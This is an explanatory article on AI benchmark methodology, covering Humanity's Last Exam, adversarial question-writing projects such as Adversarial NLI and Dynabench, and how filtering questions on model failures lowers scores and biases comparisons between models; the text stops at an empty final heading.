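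After the release, the organisers paid people to report errors and removed the faulty questions. They also looked for questions whose answers were easy to find online. If a model answered correctly with a search engine but incorrectly without one, a person checked whether the answer was easy to find. The organisers replaced some of the removed questions with others from a backup pool, and in April 2025 they finalised the test at 2,500 public questions. According to Scale Labs, models scored about the same as before.

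The private set is meant to show whether models have merely learned the public questions. If a model does much better on the public set than on private questions of equal difficulty, it probably saw the public ones in training. But Scale Labs doesn't currently publish scores on the private set, so readers of the leaderboard can't make this comparison.

People scored 95.6% on HellaSwag, so we know that nearly all its questions have an answer that a person can find, which makes its results easier to interpret. HLE covers dozens of subjects, so no one person could take it, and Phan and colleagues don't report a human score. The evidence that an HLE question has a correct answer comes from its author and a few reviewers, and some of the answers have turned out to be wrong.

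### Why the first scores were so low

In the first results, GPT-4o got 2.7% and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 got 8.0%. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, got 13.4% on the questions without images. Phan and colleagues write that the low scores are "partially by design", since they had removed questions that existing models could answer. Models still got some questions right because their answers vary from one try to the next, so a model may fail a question during the filtering and guess it correctly later. The organisers could have tested the models again and removed those questions too, but chose to leave them in.

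Phan and colleagues also warn that small changes in scores near zero aren't strong evidence of progress. A model can score above zero by guessing on the multiple-choice questions, which make up 24% of the test and have at least five options each. If each had exactly five, a model that guessed blindly on all of them and got everything else wrong would score about 4.8%, which is higher than GPT-4o's score.

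Suppose a new model scores 4.7%, two points more than GPT-4o. On 2,500 questions, this difference is almost four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in which questions are in the test. But the new model might just guess more evenly among the options, while GPT-4o tends to choose the same tempting wrong answers that got the questions past the filter. In that case, the higher score wouldn't show that the new model knows more. Summer Yue of Scale AI also said that the scores below 10% in the final round of testing could be due to randomness.

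The filter also complicates HLE's other measurement, "calibration error", which is the typical gap between a model's stated confidence in its answers and its accuracy. The first models tested had calibration errors above 80%, which Scale Labs regards as strong evidence that they make things up.

However, selecting questions that models get wrong would make even a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model is 90% confident in each of 1,000 answers and gets 900 right. If an evaluator keeps only the 100 questions it got wrong, the model will still be 90% confident in its answers but get none right. The early models may well have been overconfident in general, but HLE exaggerates the overconfidence of models like those used to filter its questions.

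### From 3% to 55%

Despite the low early scores, Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would exceed 50% by the end of 2025. On the public leaderboard, the best models were still well short of that when *Nature* published the HLE study in January 2026 as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a paper from the following month, reports a top score of about 38%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led CAIS's own ranking on February 2, according to the forecasting site Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's model will be ranked first as of 18 December 2026* (2026).

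Whether the prediction came true depends partly on what counts as a model's score. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI reported 50.7% for Grok 4 Heavy on the questions without images. That system ran several copies of the model in parallel and let them search the web and run code. The first scores, from January 2025, came from single models without such tools.

| Date | Model | Score | Questions |
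|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | GPT-4o | 2.7% | all |
| January 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | all |
| Early 2025 | o3-mini | 13.4% | text only |
| May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | all |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 55.5% | text only |

Wikipedia and Scale Labs' leaderboard both give the May 2026 figure for Gemini. The August figure is from Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, which uses the 2,158 questions without images and accepts one answer per question. Claude Opus 5 scored 54.9%, about 13 questions behind. Each score has a margin of error of about 2 points, so this difference doesn't show which model is better.

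Scale Labs, which uses all 2,500 HLE questions, listed a top score of 54.8% after an update in September 2026. It ranks one model above another only if their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. The leader was alone in first place, and five models with scores between 44.3% and 46.5% shared second. HLE scores therefore still separated the best model from the next best, and the test wasn't close to saturated.

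An increase from 8% to about 55% in under two years is too large to come from noise or guessing. A model that guessed at random on the multiple-choice questions would still have to answer about two thirds of the exact-answer questions correctly to reach 55%. Some of the increase could come from models seeing the public questions in training, but people outside the labs can't easily tell how much without scores on the private set. Scale Labs cautions that even a high score would show expert-level performance only on questions with definite answers, and wouldn't show that a model can do research on its own.

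### HLE-Rolling and HLE-Diamond

CAIS also maintains HLE-Rolling, a version of the test that changes over time. Over the past year, the organisers have corrected it using their own checks and feedback from outside experts. In the September 17, 2026 version, they also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from their held-out set, which amounts to another round of filtering more than a year and a half after the first. HLE-Rolling is meant to give researchers a test to switch to once models score as high on the original as its faulty questions and answers allow.

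A month later, Artificial Analysis dropped the original HLE from its overall index of model ability, and now lists it as a legacy evaluation. Artificial Analysis (2026) instead uses HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question version from CAIS and Scale AI. Half the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it, GPT-6 Astra 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 60%.

Artificial Analysis calls HLE-Diamond "refined", but its announcement doesn't explain how CAIS and Scale AI chose the 1,000 questions. The even split suggests that they picked a fixed number of each kind. They might also have removed easy questions, faulty questions or both. Removing easy questions would lower scores, while removing questions with wrong answers in the key would raise the scores of strong models. HLE did have such faulty questions, since *HLE-Verified* (2026) examined a set of problematic HLE questions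 and found that only about half of the answers were fully valid.

The scores of 55.5% on HLE in August and 68% on HLE-Diamond in October come from different models and different sets of questions, so the difference between them doesn't represent 12.5 points of progress. It also doesn't show whether HLE-Diamond is harder or easier than the original.

The mix of questions also affects how far apart the models are. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning questions, but Opus scored 58% on the knowledge questions and Astra only 50%. If w is the share of reasoning questions, Opus's lead in points is

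lead = (1 − w) × (58 − 50)

With an even split between knowledge and reasoning questions, Opus leads by 4 points. If 80% of the questions tested reasoning, the same models would be 1.6 points apart, and on reasoning questions alone they would tie. By the simple formula for independent scores, the overall lead of 4 points is 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the 8-point lead on knowledge is 2.5 standard errors. The separate scores are better evidence of a difference than the combined score, and they also show that the difference is in knowledge.

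The reasoning questions may once have been much harder for models. The models that filtered HLE in 2024 were mostly worse at long chains of reasoning than today's, so they would have failed many questions that a model could answer by reasoning for longer. Longer reasoning doesn't make a question about an obscure fact easier. That would explain why the leading models now do worse on the knowledge questions, although the way CAIS and Scale AI selected the two halves could also have contributed.

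In the same update, Artificial Analysis used a much milder filter to pick its hard subset of physics problems from CritPt v2. Seven frontier models had each tried every problem five times, and Artificial Analysis dropped only the 30 problems that all seven solved on every attempt. HLE was stricter, keeping an exact-answer question only if every model got it wrong. Scores therefore started much higher on the CritPt subset. GPT-6 Astra solved 72% of its problems when it came into use, while the best models of early 2025 initially scored close to zero on HLE.

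## What happens when people write questions to fool a model?

Contributors to HLE could revise and resubmit a question if a model answered it correctly. Some researchers have built benchmarks around this cycle. A writer types a question, sees the model's answer at once, and revises the question until the model gets it wrong. Other people then check that the question is sound. Unlike filtering, which only selects from existing questions, this process lets writers notice which kinds of questions a model struggles with and write more of them.

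### Adversarial NLI

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used this method for natural language inference. The model is given a short passage and a statement, and must classify the statement as definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, based on the passage. Random guessing gives 33% accuracy.

Crowdworkers received a passage and one of the three labels, and had to write a statement that fit the label but that the model would label differently. After each attempt, they saw the probability the model gave to each label, so they could tell whether a revision was closer to fooling it. They had five attempts per passage in the first round and ten in later rounds, and earned a bonus if they fooled the model and other workers confirmed their label. One worker, given a passage about a goose that ran onto a rugby field and left to the sound of the crowd chanting its name,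 wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This is correct, but the model chose "neither".

At least two other people checked each apparent failure. If they disagreed with each other, a third person broke the tie.

After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model, partly on the new statements, and asked writers to fool it. They started with BERT and then switched to RoBERTa. In the second and third rounds, they trained several copies of RoBERTa and picked one at random for each attempt, so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single copy. The first two rounds used passages from Wikipedia, and the third added passages from news, fiction and other sources.

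| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model the writers tried to fool | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with more training |
| Statements the model apparently got wrong | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Errors that checkers confirmed | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average attempts per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| That model's accuracy on the round's test | 0% | 19.3% | 20.4% |
| RoBERTa's accuracy after training on all rounds | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

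Writers found it much harder to fool RoBERTa than BERT. The rate of confirmed errors rose slightly in the third round, but the passages had changed, so the rise doesn't mean that the model had got worse. On Wikipedia passages alone, the rate fell to 6.9%.

Checkers confirmed 62% of the apparent failures in the first round but about half in the later rounds. As models improve, a growing share of their apparent failures may come from faulty or debatable statements. Even after the checks, an expert who reviewed 500 examples from each round considered 3% to 4% ambiguous or questionably labelled.

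BERT's answers matched the writers' for about 70% of the statements in the first round, but it scored 0% on that round's test because the test contained only its confirmed failures. RoBERTa scored above zero on the later tests because one copy of the model could be right about statements that another copy had got wrong. Its scores were still well below chance, so the writers had found weaknesses that the copies shared.

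Which model the questions were written to fool also affected which model scored higher. When Nie and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on the same ordinary examples, RoBERTa scored about 91% on an ordinary test and BERT about 87%. But on the questions written to fool RoBERTa, RoBERTa scored 25.4% in the second round and 22.1% in the third, while BERT scored about 29% in both.

The writers' tactics changed too. Statements that depended on numbers, such as dates and ages, made up 38% of the first round's examples but well under 20% of the third's. More of the later statements required outside knowledge or depended on the meaning of a particular word. The rounds therefore differ in what they test as well as in difficulty.

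Training on all three rounds raised RoBERTa's scores considerably, but much of its success on the last two rounds could come from patterns in how people phrase true and false statements rather than from using the passages. When trained and tested on the statements alone, it still scored 46.3% and 42.8% on those rounds, only about 2 points less than with the passages.

### Stronger and weaker adversaries

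In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) ran the same procedure with three models to find out how much the questions depend on the model. Writers read a Wikipedia passage from SQuAD, asked a question about it and highlighted the answer. The model won if its answer shared enough words with the writer's to get an F1 score above 40. Writers beat BiDAF, an older and weaker reading system, 59.4% of the time, BERT 47.1% of the time and RoBERTa 44.0% of the time. The researchers kept 12,000 questions for each model.

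The researchers then retrained each model that people had tried to fool, using the same data but a different random starting point. The original models had matched the expected answer exactly on none of the test questions, while the retrained copies did so on between 12% and 19% of them. Some of the questions were therefore hard only for one particular copy of a model.

The next table gives F1 scores for models trained only on ordinary SQuAD questions. The people were other crowdworkers, not experts.

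| | Ordinary questions | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 70.1 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| BERT | 86.9 | 60.5 | 35.9 | 28.9 |
| RoBERTa | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| People | not measured | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

Questions written to fool a stronger model were harder for all three models, including those not used to collect them, so some of the difficulty carries over from one model to another. But although BERT and RoBERTa scored about the same on ordinary questions, each did worse than the other on the questions written to fool it. RoBERTa scored 7.6 points higher than BERT on BERT's set and 2.2 points lower on its own.

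People also found the later sets harder, but their score fell by only about 5 points from the first set to the last, while BERT's fell by more than 30. The human scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers removed every test question that none of three checkers could answer as the writer intended, and some of those questions were probably sound but difficult. The removed questions made up 12% of those written against BiDAF and 17% of those written against RoBERTa.

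Questions written to fool a weak model were more useful for training than for testing. After training on 10,000 ordinary questions, RoBERTa scored 22.1 on questions written to fool it. When it was trained instead on 10,000 questions written to fool BiDAF, the weaker model, it scored 39.9, close to the 41.0 it reached after training on questions written to fool RoBERTa itself.

### Dynabench

Facebook turned the procedure into a public website in September 2020. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes how anyone could try to fool a current model in a browser and explain why it had failed, while other people checked the results. The organisers would then use the new examples to train better models, put those on the site and start another round, so the test would keep getting harder instead of saturating.

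The site opened with four tasks: natural language inference, reading comprehension, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and detecting hate speech. Its main measure was the share of people's attempts that produced a confirmed error, which ranged from 33% to 44%. Kiela and colleagues caution against comparing these rates across tasks, since the models and the web forms differed. Comparing them over time is also risky because the rate depends on how skilled and persistent the writers are and on the passages they receive, as the third round of Adversarial NLI had shown.

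Some of these problems have partial remedies. In the task on positive and negative texts, writers produced more varied sentences when they edited a real product review than when they started from scratch. Using several models as adversaries makes the questions less dependent on one model's weaknesses, though future models can't be included. Kiela and colleagues also recommend keeping the earlier rounds, because a new model might fail on questions that earlier models had learned to answer.

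Cost was another objection. An Adversarial NLI example cost about $1 to write and check, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for examples in two ordinary collections. The cost tends to rise as models improve, since writers need more attempts to fool them. Kiela and colleagues were betting that the resulting tests would last long enough to justify the expense.

In 2021, Facebook AI let outside researchers set up their own tasks on Dynabench, which had by then collected 400,000 raw examples (Facebook AI, 2021). It later handed the site to MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for benchmarks of computing hardware. MLCommons reports more than 1,800 registered users and 500,000 examples, and planned to use the site for competitions about the quality of datasets. MLCommons' *Data-centric ML Research Working Group* lists other aims, including adapting the site for experiments with large language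 models and finding a way to fund it. Dynabench has thus become a general tool for research on data, rather than the continuous test of the best models that its makers had proposed.

### Training on the questions

Adversarial NLI and Dynabench were also meant to produce better training data, on the theory that a model improves most by training on examples it gets wrong. Existing datasets couldn't show whether this works because they differed in their passages, writers and pay. To test it, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues ran a randomised study with 984 crowdworkers, 741 of whom wrote questions (*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, 2021).

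The researchers randomly assigned each writer to fool BERT, to fool a similar model called ELECTRA, or to write ordinary questions without a model. All three groups worked from the same passages for the same base pay, and the first two earned 15 cents extra for each question that fooled the model. The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of adversarial and ordinary questions.

Training on adversarial questions helped models answer other adversarial questions. RoBERTa got 6 to 10 percentage points more answers exactly right on the three *Beat the AI* sets after training on questions that had fooled BERT than after training on ordinary ones. For questions from other sources, ordinary training usually worked better. When Kaushik and colleagues tested BERT on 12 outside collections, ordinary training gave significantly better results on nine, with an advantage of more than 10 points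 on six of them. In one biomedical collection, BERT got 35.1% of answers exactly right after ordinary training and 23.5% after adversarial training. Adversarial training often did better on DROP, a collection whose question writers also had to beat a model.

The researchers also trained models on a random selection of questions from the writers who had a model to fool, including questions that the model had answered correctly. This usually worked better than training only on the questions that had fooled it. A question's value for training therefore didn't come from having fooled the model.

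The adversarial questions were also less typical of what people ask. In sets of about 1,100 questions each, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that had fooled BERT. Writers had probably noticed that BERT was good at finding dates and asked for them less often.

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) suspected that one round was too few. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, they collected 20 rounds of natural language inference data on only ten passages, so that writers could explore each passage thoroughly. One group wrote without a model, another tried to fool the same model throughout, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements per round. The test consisted of about 1,000 statements that researchers in the field had written without a model.

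Ordinary statements gave the best results for the first four rounds, but then their benefit levelled off. After 20 rounds, the model trained on the third group's statements scored 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements, which implies that the latter scored about 79%. People scored 93.2%. The third group's statements were also longer and more varied, contrary to Samuel Bowman and George Dahl's worry that writers would concentrate on a few oddities. These statements cost about twice as much to collect.

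These results are compatible with those of Kaushik and colleagues, who tested their models on unfamiliar passages. Wallace and colleagues tested theirs on the same ten passages used for the training statements. When they switched to two outside tests, all three kinds of training data gave similar results. Many rounds of adversarial writing can therefore teach a model more about familiar material, but neither study found a general benefit on unfamiliar material.

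A lopsided collection can still be good for training, particularly if the researchers mix it with ordinary examples, but in a test it skews the score. Adversarial NLI's training sets also included statements that the model had labelled correctly, while its test sets contained only confirmed failures. Such a test can show that a model has a particular weakness and whether its successor still has it, but the score doesn't estimate how often the model errs on ordinary questions. Kiela and colleagues recommend testing models on both adversarial and ordinary questions.

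### Writing against frontier models

The models in these experiments were small by today's standards, and crowdworkers without specialist knowledge could fool them. Fooling a frontier model takes more expertise, as with HLE, and so does checking the answers. Some researchers now use other models for parts of this work.

*AdversaBench* (2026) automates the whole process, starting from 45 prompts that people wrote, each with a reference answer. One model rewrites the prompt up to five times to try to make the target model fail, and three other models judge the target's answers. If the judges disagree, a fourth decides. The reference answer gives the judges a definite standard, provided the rewriting hasn't changed the correct answer.

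*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) uses people only to settle disputes. Models including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus write questions for one another on 44 topics, and each must be able to answer its own questions correctly. To catch careless mistakes, each model criticises and revises its work up to five times before submitting it. Models can then object that an answer is wrong or that a question has no clear answer, and people rule on the contested claims.

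The four strongest writers always produced a valid question within five attempts, but GPT-3.5, an old model included for comparison, did so on only 8 of the 44 topics. Of 2,464 planned pairings between a writer and an answerer, 1,897 (77%) had a valid question. People had to rule on just 61 claims in the main experiment, about one for every 40 planned pairings. The researchers then ranked the models with a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates players' strength from who beats whom, as chess ratings do.

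Because many models write the questions, the ranking depends less on any one model's weaknesses than the scores in Adversarial NLI did. But the model that writes a question has to know the answer, so the test can't include questions that no current model can solve, which HLE was designed to collect. People also see only the claims that a model disputes, so if the models share a misconception, they may all accept the same wrong answer and nobody will check it.

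## Why does accuracy fall, and is the comparison between models still fair?

When evaluators revise a saturated test, scores may drop because the new questions are harder. They may also drop because the revision removed a clue that gave answers away, the models haven't seen the questions before, lucky guesses are rarer, or the answer key contains more mistakes. If evaluators kept questions because a model failed them, some of those failures were bad luck. Filtering questions this way also makes the comparison between models less fair, because it tends to lower the score of the model used as the filter more than the scores of other models.

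### Six causes of a lower score

| Cause | Example | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|
| Harder content | Two extra relevant clauses cut Gemma2-9B's score on school mathematics from 79% to 42% | See whether people also find the questions harder |
| Lost shortcuts | BERT scored 75% on SWAG without seeing the beginning of the question | Hide part of each old question and test again |
| Unseen items | New values and wording lowered the average on 2024 AIME problems by 14 points, but by only 1 point on a less widely used test | Write new questions of the same difficulty |
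| Less guessing | Fewer lucky guesses explain 2.5 points of GPT-4o's drop from MMLU to MMLU-Pro | Calculate the expected gain from guessing |
| Wrong keys | Only about half the answers to a set of problematic HLE questions were fully valid | Have experts answer the questions again |
| Selection on chance failures | Retrained copies of three models answered 12% to 19% of the questions that the originals had all failed | Test the adversary again with fresh answers |

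Accuracy can fall because the content is harder, which is usually what evaluators want. When it falls because a shortcut is gone or the questions are new to the models, the lower score is more accurate, since the old one overstated what the models could do. Fewer lucky guesses also lower scores, but that drop gives no new information about ability. Errors in the answer key and chance failures make the new score too low.

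Accuracy often falls for several reasons at once. Bartolo and colleagues found that the longest run of words shared by a question and its passage averaged 3.0 words in ordinary SQuAD questions and 2.0 in questions written to fool RoBERTa. Questions with less overlap were harder for all three of their models, which had apparently been using matching words to find the answer. People's scores fell too, so the content was probably also harder, and the retrained copies show that some failures were due to chance. These figures don't show exactly how much each of the three causes contributed.

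Small drops may come from how evaluators sample questions alone. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports that changing the sampling, without any adversary, moved a model's accuracy over a range that averaged 3.4 points in English and 5.0 in Korean.

### How filtering selects bad luck

Suppose that a pool contains 1,000 questions. A model has a 95% chance of answering each of 600 easy questions correctly, a 50% chance on 300 medium ones and a 5% chance on 100 hard ones, so its expected score is 72.5%. An evaluator has the model try every question k times and keeps only those it gets wrong every time. A question with a success chance of p survives with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so if the model then answers the surviving questions afresh, its expected score is roughly

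retest score = Σ p(1 − p)ᵏ / Σ (1 − p)ᵏ

where the sums run over all the questions in the pool.

| | Full pool | Failed once | Failed five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions (95%) | 600 | 30 | almost none |
| Medium questions (50%) | 300 | 150 | 9 |
| Hard questions (5%) | 100 | 95 | 77 |
| Total | 1,000 | 275 | 87 |
| Same model, fresh answers | 72.5% | 39% | 10% |
| Equally able model with unrelated failures | 72.5% | 72.5% | 72.5% |

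After one try, 275 questions are left, including 30 that the model nearly always gets right. The model scores 0% if the evaluator reuses the answers from the filter, and 39% if the model answers the questions again. The difference is entirely due to bad luck on the first try, which is also why the first models tested on HLE scored above zero. The rest of the drop, from 72.5% to 39%, is real in one sense, because the remaining questions are harder for this model on average.

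The 275 questions may not be harder for a different model. Suppose a second model also scores 72.5% on the pool, but its failures are unrelated to the first model's. The 275 questions are then a random sample for the second model, so it still scores 72.5% and appears to be 33 points better. Even if it had scored only 60% on the pool, it would beat the first by about 21 points. When the pool scores are equal, the comparison is fair if exactly the same questions are easy and hard for both models, because both then score 39%. If question difficulty matches between the models on a random half of the questions and is unrelated on the rest, the second model scores about 56%.

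Requiring five failures removes most of the questions the first model missed through bad luck, but it makes the comparison less fair because the test now concentrates on that model's weaknesses. The first model scores about 10% on a fresh try, while a model with unrelated failures still scores 72.5%, so the second model's artificial lead grows from 33 points to 63.

### How much models' failures overlap

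Real models don't fail independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models improve.

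These studies are only indirect evidence about filtering. Kim and colleagues measured whether two models give the same wrong answer, not whether they fail on the same questions. Two good models will also seem to share an error if both are right and the answer key is wrong. Still, the models agree so often that their failures are unlikely to be fully unrelated, and the 33-point lead in the example is close to the worst case for a single try.

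*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a recent grammar test, gives more direct evidence. Linguists in 30 languages wrote sentences that fooled at least two of five language models into misjudging whether the sentence was correct. The test scores models with a correlation coefficient that is 1 for perfect answers, 0 for chance and −1 if every answer is wrong. Claude Fable 5, which wasn't among the five models, scored 0.53 on the sentences that had fooled two of them, 0.44 on those that had fooled three and −0.05 on those that had fooled four or five. The groups differ in how many of their sentences contain errors, so only the trend is meaningful. It suggests that Fable's failures are related to those of the five models.

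Other results show that the overlap is incomplete. *DRBENCHER* (2026), a program that generates research questions for AI agents, filtered out questions that gpt-oss-120b answered correctly, then repeated the filtering with a weaker model, Llama 4 Maverick. About 79% of the questions that passed the first filter also passed the second. If all models found the same questions hard, a weaker model would hardly ever succeed where a stronger one fails. gpt-oss-120b therefore probably failed some of the other 21% by chance and some because of weaknesses that other models don't share.

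A filter can also have almost no effect on stronger models' scores. *MedPRMBench* (2026), which tests whether models can find mistakes in medical reasoning, has a hard subset of 700 samples. These samples had to meet several conditions, one of which was that GPT-4o-mini had failed the underlying medical question in all eight tries. On average, nine frontier models scored only 1.5 points lower on this subset than on the full test. GPT-4o-mini was a much weaker model, and answering a medical question is a different task from finding a mistake in someone else's reasoning.

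### Eighteen adversaries on the same tests

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how much the choice of adversary matters by filtering four existing tests with each of 18 models in turn. The models ranged from very small ones to DeBERTa, one of the strongest language-understanding models of the time. In two of the tests, MNLI and SNLI, the model must judge whether a statement follows from a short text. The other two are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

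Phang and colleagues filtered questions with a version of AFLite, the method developed for WinoGrande. They replaced RoBERTa with each adversary in turn, and trained the classifiers on separate questions from the ones to be filtered. They then scored all 18 models on every filtered test and averaged the results over several runs. They trained the scored models separately from the adversaries, even when both started from the same pretrained model.

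Filtering with stronger adversaries generally left questions that were harder for all models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but after filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, where guessing would give 33%. Scores on the common-sense tests changed less, and most models stayed well above chance.

Models built on the same pretrained model as the adversary were at the greatest disadvantage. Nearly all of them ranked several places lower than on the full test, and none ranked higher. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall. The scored models and the adversary were trained separately after pretraining, so bad luck on one set of answers can't explain the whole effect. Some of the weaknesses must come from the shared pretraining.

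The order of the other models also changed with the adversary, especially on MNLI and SNLI. Some of this is noise, because all the models scored between 35% and 45% on those tests after filtering with the strongest adversaries, and a few questions could move a model several places. Many of the models were also nearly tied before filtering. The best five scored between 92.6% and 93.1% on the full SNLI test, so a new order among them doesn't necessarily mean the filter reversed a real difference. On the common-sense tests, stronger models still tended to rank higher after filtering, though not in a consistent order.

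The questions that survived filtering also had lower agreement among human labellers than the full tests did, and stronger adversaries left questions with even lower agreement. Five crowdworkers had labelled each MNLI and SNLI question, and questions stayed in the tests if at least three agreed. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the surviving questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. In all three cases, the ranking of the best models comes to depend on the questions whose answers are most open to dispute. For ambiguous questions, Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more human judgments and asking models to predict how people's answers divide.

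Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern in the last two rounds of Adversarial NLI. Most models scored about as well as guessing, but RoBERTa, the adversary that the questions were written to fool, scored clearly worse. With so few adversaries to compare, they drew no firm conclusion about tests that people write.

### Using several models as the filter

Even when a panel of several models filters the questions, each member can be at a disadvantage. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves that a member's own result can never raise its score on the questions the panel keeps if the evaluator scores the same answers the filter used.

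Suppose a panel of eight models keeps a question if fewer than half of them solve it. One model's answer affects the outcome only when exactly three of the other seven have solved the question. If this model also solves it, the total reaches four and the panel drops the question; otherwise the question stays in. So among the questions where a model's answer decides the outcome, the panel keeps only those the model failed.

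Li measured the size of this penalty by forming random panels of models from old test results. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, a panel member lost 4.1 points when the panel had eight models and 0.4 when it had 96. On MMLU, under the rule used to build MMLU-Pro, the loss was 6.5 points with eight models and 1.0 with 64.

Li also scored the BigCodeBench panel members on a second set of answers to the same tasks, using a different prompt format. With eight models, the penalty fell from about 4 points to 1.2. About 30% of the penalty therefore carried over to the new answers, and the rest came from bad luck or sensitivity to the prompt in the first set.

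Filtering can also disadvantage models related to those on the panel. Four of the eight models on MMLU-Pro's panel came from the Llama 2 line. Li compared models' scores on all MMLU questions with their scores on the questions MMLU-Pro retained. In 36 cases, one model scored significantly higher than another on the full set but significantly lower on the retained questions. The model that fell behind was always a descendant of Llama-2-7B or Llama-2-13B.

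Other comparisons were much less affected. Among the 35 models that scored at least 30% on the retained questions and weren't descendants of the panel models, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order. Random sets of questions produced between 1 and 8 such changes. MMLU-Pro also removed questions in a later review, and Li couldn't separate the effects of that review from those of the filter. Still, there is little sign that the selection distorted the ranking of models outside the Llama 2 line that scored well above the guessing level.

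Burkert and colleagues ran a similar check on current models. For each of the five companies with a model on their panel, they kept only the sentences that had fooled at least two of the other four panel models, then compared the change in that company's scores with the change in other companies' scores. Relative to other companies' models, Meta's gained 0.11, DeepSeek's and xAI's gained 0.07 each, and Google's gained 0.02. The best score on the whole test is 0.36, so a penalty of 0.11 for having a model on the panel is substantial. The xAI panel model isn't on the leaderboard, so xAI's penalty comes entirely from its other models. OpenAI's models gained nothing, perhaps because its panel model, GPT-4o, was much older than the company's newest models and had different weaknesses.

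Kiela and colleagues caution that a panel can stand in for future models only if its members are reasonably good at the task, and even then it may not.

Evaluators can avoid unfairness within the panel by removing only the questions that every model solves. Each model then loses the same number of correct answers, so their order can't change. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of the knowledge needed to teach early reading, removed 237 of the 377 questions in its English version, more than the 217 that all ten panel models had solved. The ranking still stayed the same, as it did for the Kiswahili version, where nearly half of the removed questions were ones that at least one model had missed. Removing only the questions that every model solves leaves a much easier test than keeping only those that every model fails.

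### What filtering leaves out

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) also object that adversarial filtering removes questions about skills the adversary already has, whereas a benchmark should test all the skills a task requires. If the adversary answers questions about dates well, few of them will survive, and a later model that answers them badly will lose few points. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) adds that large numbers of adversarial questions can give rare cases too much weight.

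Bowman and Dahl also worry that filtering rewards models for being "different without being better". A model can top the leaderboard while making as many mistakes as the adversary, as long as its mistakes are on questions that the test leaves out. A developer could even avoid the adversary's training data so that the new model would make different mistakes. Bowman and Dahl give no evidence that anyone has used this strategy, but the model with unrelated failures in the example above would benefit in the same way.

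They want evaluators to replace filtering with better ordinary tests that have more varied questions, more reliable labels and enough items to detect small differences. They estimate that 500,000 simple questions with ten human labels each would cost more than $1 million. They also say that detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about 100 times as many questions as detecting one from 80% to 81%. The simple formula for independent scores gives a factor of only about 12, but even 12 times as many questions would be hard to afford if only experts can write them.

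### The case for testing on failures

Kiela and colleagues argue that adversarial questions are justified because ordinary tests miss real failures. Models had scored above people on several benchmarks but still failed simple examples that tested the same skills. They also argue that a system's worst performance matters more than its average when people rely on it in a critical setting.

The grammar test supports part of this argument. Burkert and colleagues also tried some of the models on 541 other sentences, none of which had fooled more than one panel model. GPT-5.5 scored 0.90 on these at its high reasoning setting, and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.89. On the benchmark itself, GPT-5.5 scored 0.18 and Fable 0.36. Neither model was used to select the sentences, and OpenAI's models showed no family penalty. The benchmark therefore revealed a difference between the two models that didn't show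 up on the easier sentences.

Burkert and colleagues left out every sentence that two or more panel models got wrong, so their reference set of 541 sentences is easier than the linguists' full collection, even though they describe it as having no adversarial selection. The gap between 0.90 and 0.18 is therefore partly due to selecting easier sentences for one set and harder sentences for the other.

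The defenders are right that a model's failures on sound questions are real, however rare those questions are. A hard set can also separate models that tie on an ordinary one. But if a certain kind of question makes up 2% of what users ask, a model that fails all of them can still be right 98% of the time. A filtered test also doesn't measure every model's worst performance, because its questions were chosen for the adversary's weaknesses, and a newer model may have others.

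Bowman and Dahl's objection about narrow coverage applies to any test made up only of questions the adversaries got wrong, however many adversaries the evaluator uses. Their worry that such tests reward models for being different from the adversary is most serious when the comparison includes the adversary or closely related models. Li's results for MMLU-Pro suggest that it matters less when neither model being compared had any connection to the filter.

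### Making the comparison fairer

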